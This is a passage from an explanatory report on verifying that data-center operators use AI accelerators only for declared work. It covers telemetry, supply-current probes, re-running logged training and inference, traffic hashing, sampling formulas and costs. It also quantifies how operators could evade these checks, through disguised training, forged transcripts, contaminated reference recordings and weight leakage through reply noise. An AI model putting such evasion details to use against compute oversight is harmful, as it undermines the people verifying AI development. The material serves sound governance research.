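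- **Signed readings:** a key built into the hardware signs each reading, which exposes substitutions and replays.
- **Verified software:** the machine checks that the monitoring program is the agreed version before running it.

Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary reading paths and monitoring firmware do not exist yet. Until they do, chip telemetry can't show whether the provider itself is lying.

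### Current in the supply cable

A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer NVIDIA accelerator than the H100. The probe, which senses changes in current, took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

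Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its fitting data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updates the model's parameters, which happens because memory speed limits that step. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the accuracy, which suggests that a much slower and cheaper instrument would be enough.

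Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four classes of disguise and tested each with a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training in three of the classes. In the fourth, which updates only a small set of parameters, it detected 48–88%, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a 100-day run would take 139–326 days on the same chips. The operator would then have to explain the extra accelerator-hours.

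Both classifiers depend on examples of training, and both did worst on disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by modelling only the declared work and flagging whatever differs from it. To escape, hidden training has to resemble a particular declared job, which is harder than merely not looking like training. The method has four steps:

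1. The verifier records the chip's current during each kind of declared work. In the experiment, these were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle.
2. Software divides the recordings into five-second windows and fits a model that scores how unusual a new window is.
3. A second set of recordings of declared work sets the threshold, at the score that 5% of those honest windows exceed.
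4. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five exceed the threshold.

Kimpson tested this on an H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The median detection delay was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

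The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during that half hour, but the period was so short that the result is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour during text generation.

Even the idle false-alarm rate would be a problem across a fleet. The example fleet has about 80,000 idle accelerators at any time, so one alarm per 8.35 hours on each would add up to about 9,600 an hour. A frontier run would set off thousands of neighboring probes together, so a verifier could probably ignore isolated alarms. But a routine software update might also change the current on thousands of accurately logged chips at once, and Kimpson did not test several GPUs together.

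### Faulty reference recordings

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work. If a declared job is missing from all of them, the failure is usually obvious. When Kimpson left both idling and prompt processing out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

The monitor's dangerous failures give no warning. In one case, idling was missing from the recordings used to fit the model but present in those used to set the threshold. Its unusual scores pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Detection of one class of hidden training also fell to zero once training contaminated the threshold recordings and made up about 5% of them.

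A verifier can test for silent failure by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not the contaminated one, which still flagged more than 99%. The test training therefore has to be as hard to distinguish from declared work as the training an operator might hide.

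Kimpson concludes that the verifier needs to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using recordings from a single session flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days. A hyperscaler would also need recordings for every kind of work it declares. That may be practical for a group of chips serving a few fixed models, but researchers running new experiments would constantly trigger alarms. An alarm shows only that the work differs from the declaration, and ordinary non-AI programs trigger alarms almost continuously.

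Gargiulo and Kulp's results, like Kimpson's, come from a single GPU. Neither study shows how the method would perform on a server with eight GPUs, let alone on a cluster training one model.

### Re-running logged work

A current reading can show that a job resembles inference, while re-running the job tests whether it produces the result in the log. Shavit proposed this in 2023 as a way to verify rules on large training runs, adapting a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues for proving who had trained a model. The operator keeps a transcript of each run, containing its settings, its data in order and copies of the model saved along the way. The check then works as follows:

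1. The operator gives the verifier hashes (cryptographic fingerprints) of the transcript.
2. The verifier chooses random pairs of consecutive saved copies.
3. A cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, repeats the training between the two copies.
4. The cluster reports whether its result matches the second copy. It allows small differences, because rounding varies slightly from one run to the next.

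Repeating one segment of the run, from one saved copy of the model to the next, takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, but it still takes a lot. If a run on 100,000 accelerators saves a copy every hour, each segment contains 100,000 accelerator-hours of work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 100 hours to repeat one. Saving copies more often would shorten the segments but take more storage.

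The larger weakness is that training transcripts can be forged. Researchers have produced false transcripts that pass early versions of the check, and a state hiding a run might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests making operators commit to their data and settings before a run starts, and keeping some of the verifier's tests secret. Committing in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning because the model generates much of the data during the run. Shavit left a provably secure version of the check as an open problem.

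Inference is easier to repeat, since a single request involves little work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists what an exact repetition requires: the chip model, the AI model, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. Cankaya proposes repeating each request on at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and releasing a verdict only if all the results match.

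To test for false inference entries, the verifier would ask the operator for the requests and replies from any sampled hour, and the replies would have to match what the declared model produces. Generating genuine replies for 240 million accelerator-hours takes about as much computing as the inference the operator claims to have done, so the same chips could not also have trained a frontier model. The check fails if the operator can invent the replies after learning which hours the verifier has chosen, or if it can pass off a few minutes of work as an hour's. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the chips should work and have proof that the replies existed at the time.

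### Hashing a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere in April 2026, describes a way to get that proof. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world hashes the passing data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the data and must produce the parts that match any hashes the verifier later picks. A secure facility can then use that data to re-run the work.

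Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter on the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The device regulates the timing of the traffic and overwrites unused fields, where an operator could hide messages.

The design aims to stop an operator from taking the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, so it does not detect hidden computing that stays inside. An operator could finish a training run undetected but would have trouble using the new model elsewhere. If the operator used it to answer customers from the same cluster, the replies would not match those of the declared model.

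Unless re-runs are exact, the verifier still has to tolerate small differences in the replies, and these can leak about 0.1 bits of information per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and the leak would be much smaller if operators made their inference exactly repeatable.

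Cankaya would place the devices around groups of a few hundred accelerators when the declared work is inference. The fast links within each group would not be monitored, but a conventional frontier training run would have to send its updates between groups through monitored cables. If the declared work is training, the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster.

### How many records to check

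The earlier sampling formula also applies to re-runs. If a fraction *q* of the records is false, *n* random checks miss all the false ones with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3 ÷ *q* checks. This number does not depend on the size of the fleet, so a hyperscaler with a million accelerators needs no more checks than a company with a thousand if the same fraction of their records is false.

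The table applies this to the 960 million inference hours in the example account.

| False share of the inference entry | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the 240-million-hour run) | 11 | 17 |
| 7.2% (a run at the 10^26 threshold) | 41 | 62 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

By the same formula, if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. In this account, 0.1% is 960,000 hours, far fewer than a threshold run needs.

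Making each check reliable is difficult. The formula assumes that a false record always fails and an honest one always passes. If faults cause 1% of honest records to fail, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 mismatches, and an operator could blame a violation on the same faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that would establish the cause of a mismatch.

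Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a trusted cluster by letting an operator prove that a reply came from a given model without revealing the model or the request. Using published speeds for a 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If no proof failed that day, the result would rule out false records above 0.028% of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof doesn't establish that the chips spent their time on the claimed work.

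Sampling also can't detect a training run on chips that are missing from the log or listed as idle, because the log has no replies from those chips to repeat.

### Matching the log to the meter

Power readings help with those cases because each log entry implies how much power the chips should have drawn. The earlier group of 100,000 accelerators, for example, draws 130 MW at full load and 110.5 MW while training. The next table shows what a meter covering only those chips would reveal if the operator gave the run a false label.

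| Label in the log | Power the label predicts | Unexplained power | Other evidence the label requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 16 MW | 95 MW | Almost no network traffic |
| Under repair | 0–16 MW | 95–110 MW | Fault reports and spare parts |
| Inference at 60% of full load | 78 MW | 33 MW | Replies to users and a daily cycle |
| Inference with every server busy | 104 MW | 6.5 MW | Many more replies |
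| Training a different model | 110.5 MW | None | Saved copies that a re-run can reproduce |

A meter easily exposes a run labelled as idle or under repair, which sampling replies can't do. It is much less effective against a run labelled as busy inference, because the traffic-based power model discussed earlier had a median error of just under 5%, or about 5 MW here, so a gap of 6.5 MW would prove little. The verifier would have to rely on the sampled replies, the facility-meter detector or the signature of the current. Only re-running can expose a false description of a declared training run.

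A verifier could also check the timing of load changes against the log. If 8,000 idle accelerators begin training, their load should rise by about 7.6 MW at the logged time and fall again when the job stops or fails. Over 100 days, there could be thousands of such changes to compare. In a similar, smaller check, Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with smart plug readings for 49 workloads, using clocks that agreed to within half a second.

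Re-running and metering also complement each other. A re-run can confirm that the declared work took place, and meter readings put some limit on what else the chips could have done.

The error rates of the different methods can't be treated as independent. In the worst cases, the telemetry classifier missed 57% of disguised training and the current classifier missed 52% before the extra rule. Both did worst on the same class of disguise, so they may well miss the same training. The share that both miss could therefore be close to 52%, rather than the 30% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

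### Scale and cost

None of these works reports a test of the combined method on a working data center. The telemetry study tested nothing larger than eight-GPU servers, and the facility-meter detector has been tested only in simulation. The network device is a design that still needs testing in hardware. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and believe the approach could scale to clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators.

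They also don't give a price for a hyperscaler's whole fleet. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the earlier price of $3 million for a rack of 72 GB200s, a million accelerators would cost about $42 billion. The system would therefore have to cost less than about $4.2 billion ($4,200 per accelerator), and ideally less than $420 million ($420 per accelerator). Nobody has shown that probes, network devices, secure facilities and staff would fit within that budget.

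The amount of data differs greatly between methods. Telemetry produces fewer than 800,000 readings per chip per day, which take up a few megabytes. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, or 35 gigabytes a day. Probing a million accelerators this way would produce 35 million gigabytes a day. The verifier would have to process nearly all of it on site and keep only the scores, or probe only a random sample of chips, as with the rack meters. For the network device, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity would send out about 80 gigabytes a second, and the operator would have to store about 690,000 terabytes to cover 100 days. The designers consider this storage a negligible part of a data center's cost.

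Staffing may be a smaller obstacle. Shavit estimated that the firmware-based scheme would require 232,000 chip inspections a year to find a 10^25-FLOP run anywhere among 10 million chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. The estimate excludes staff to investigate alarms from current probes, which could require far more people if the false-alarm rate is near the upper limit in Kimpson's test.
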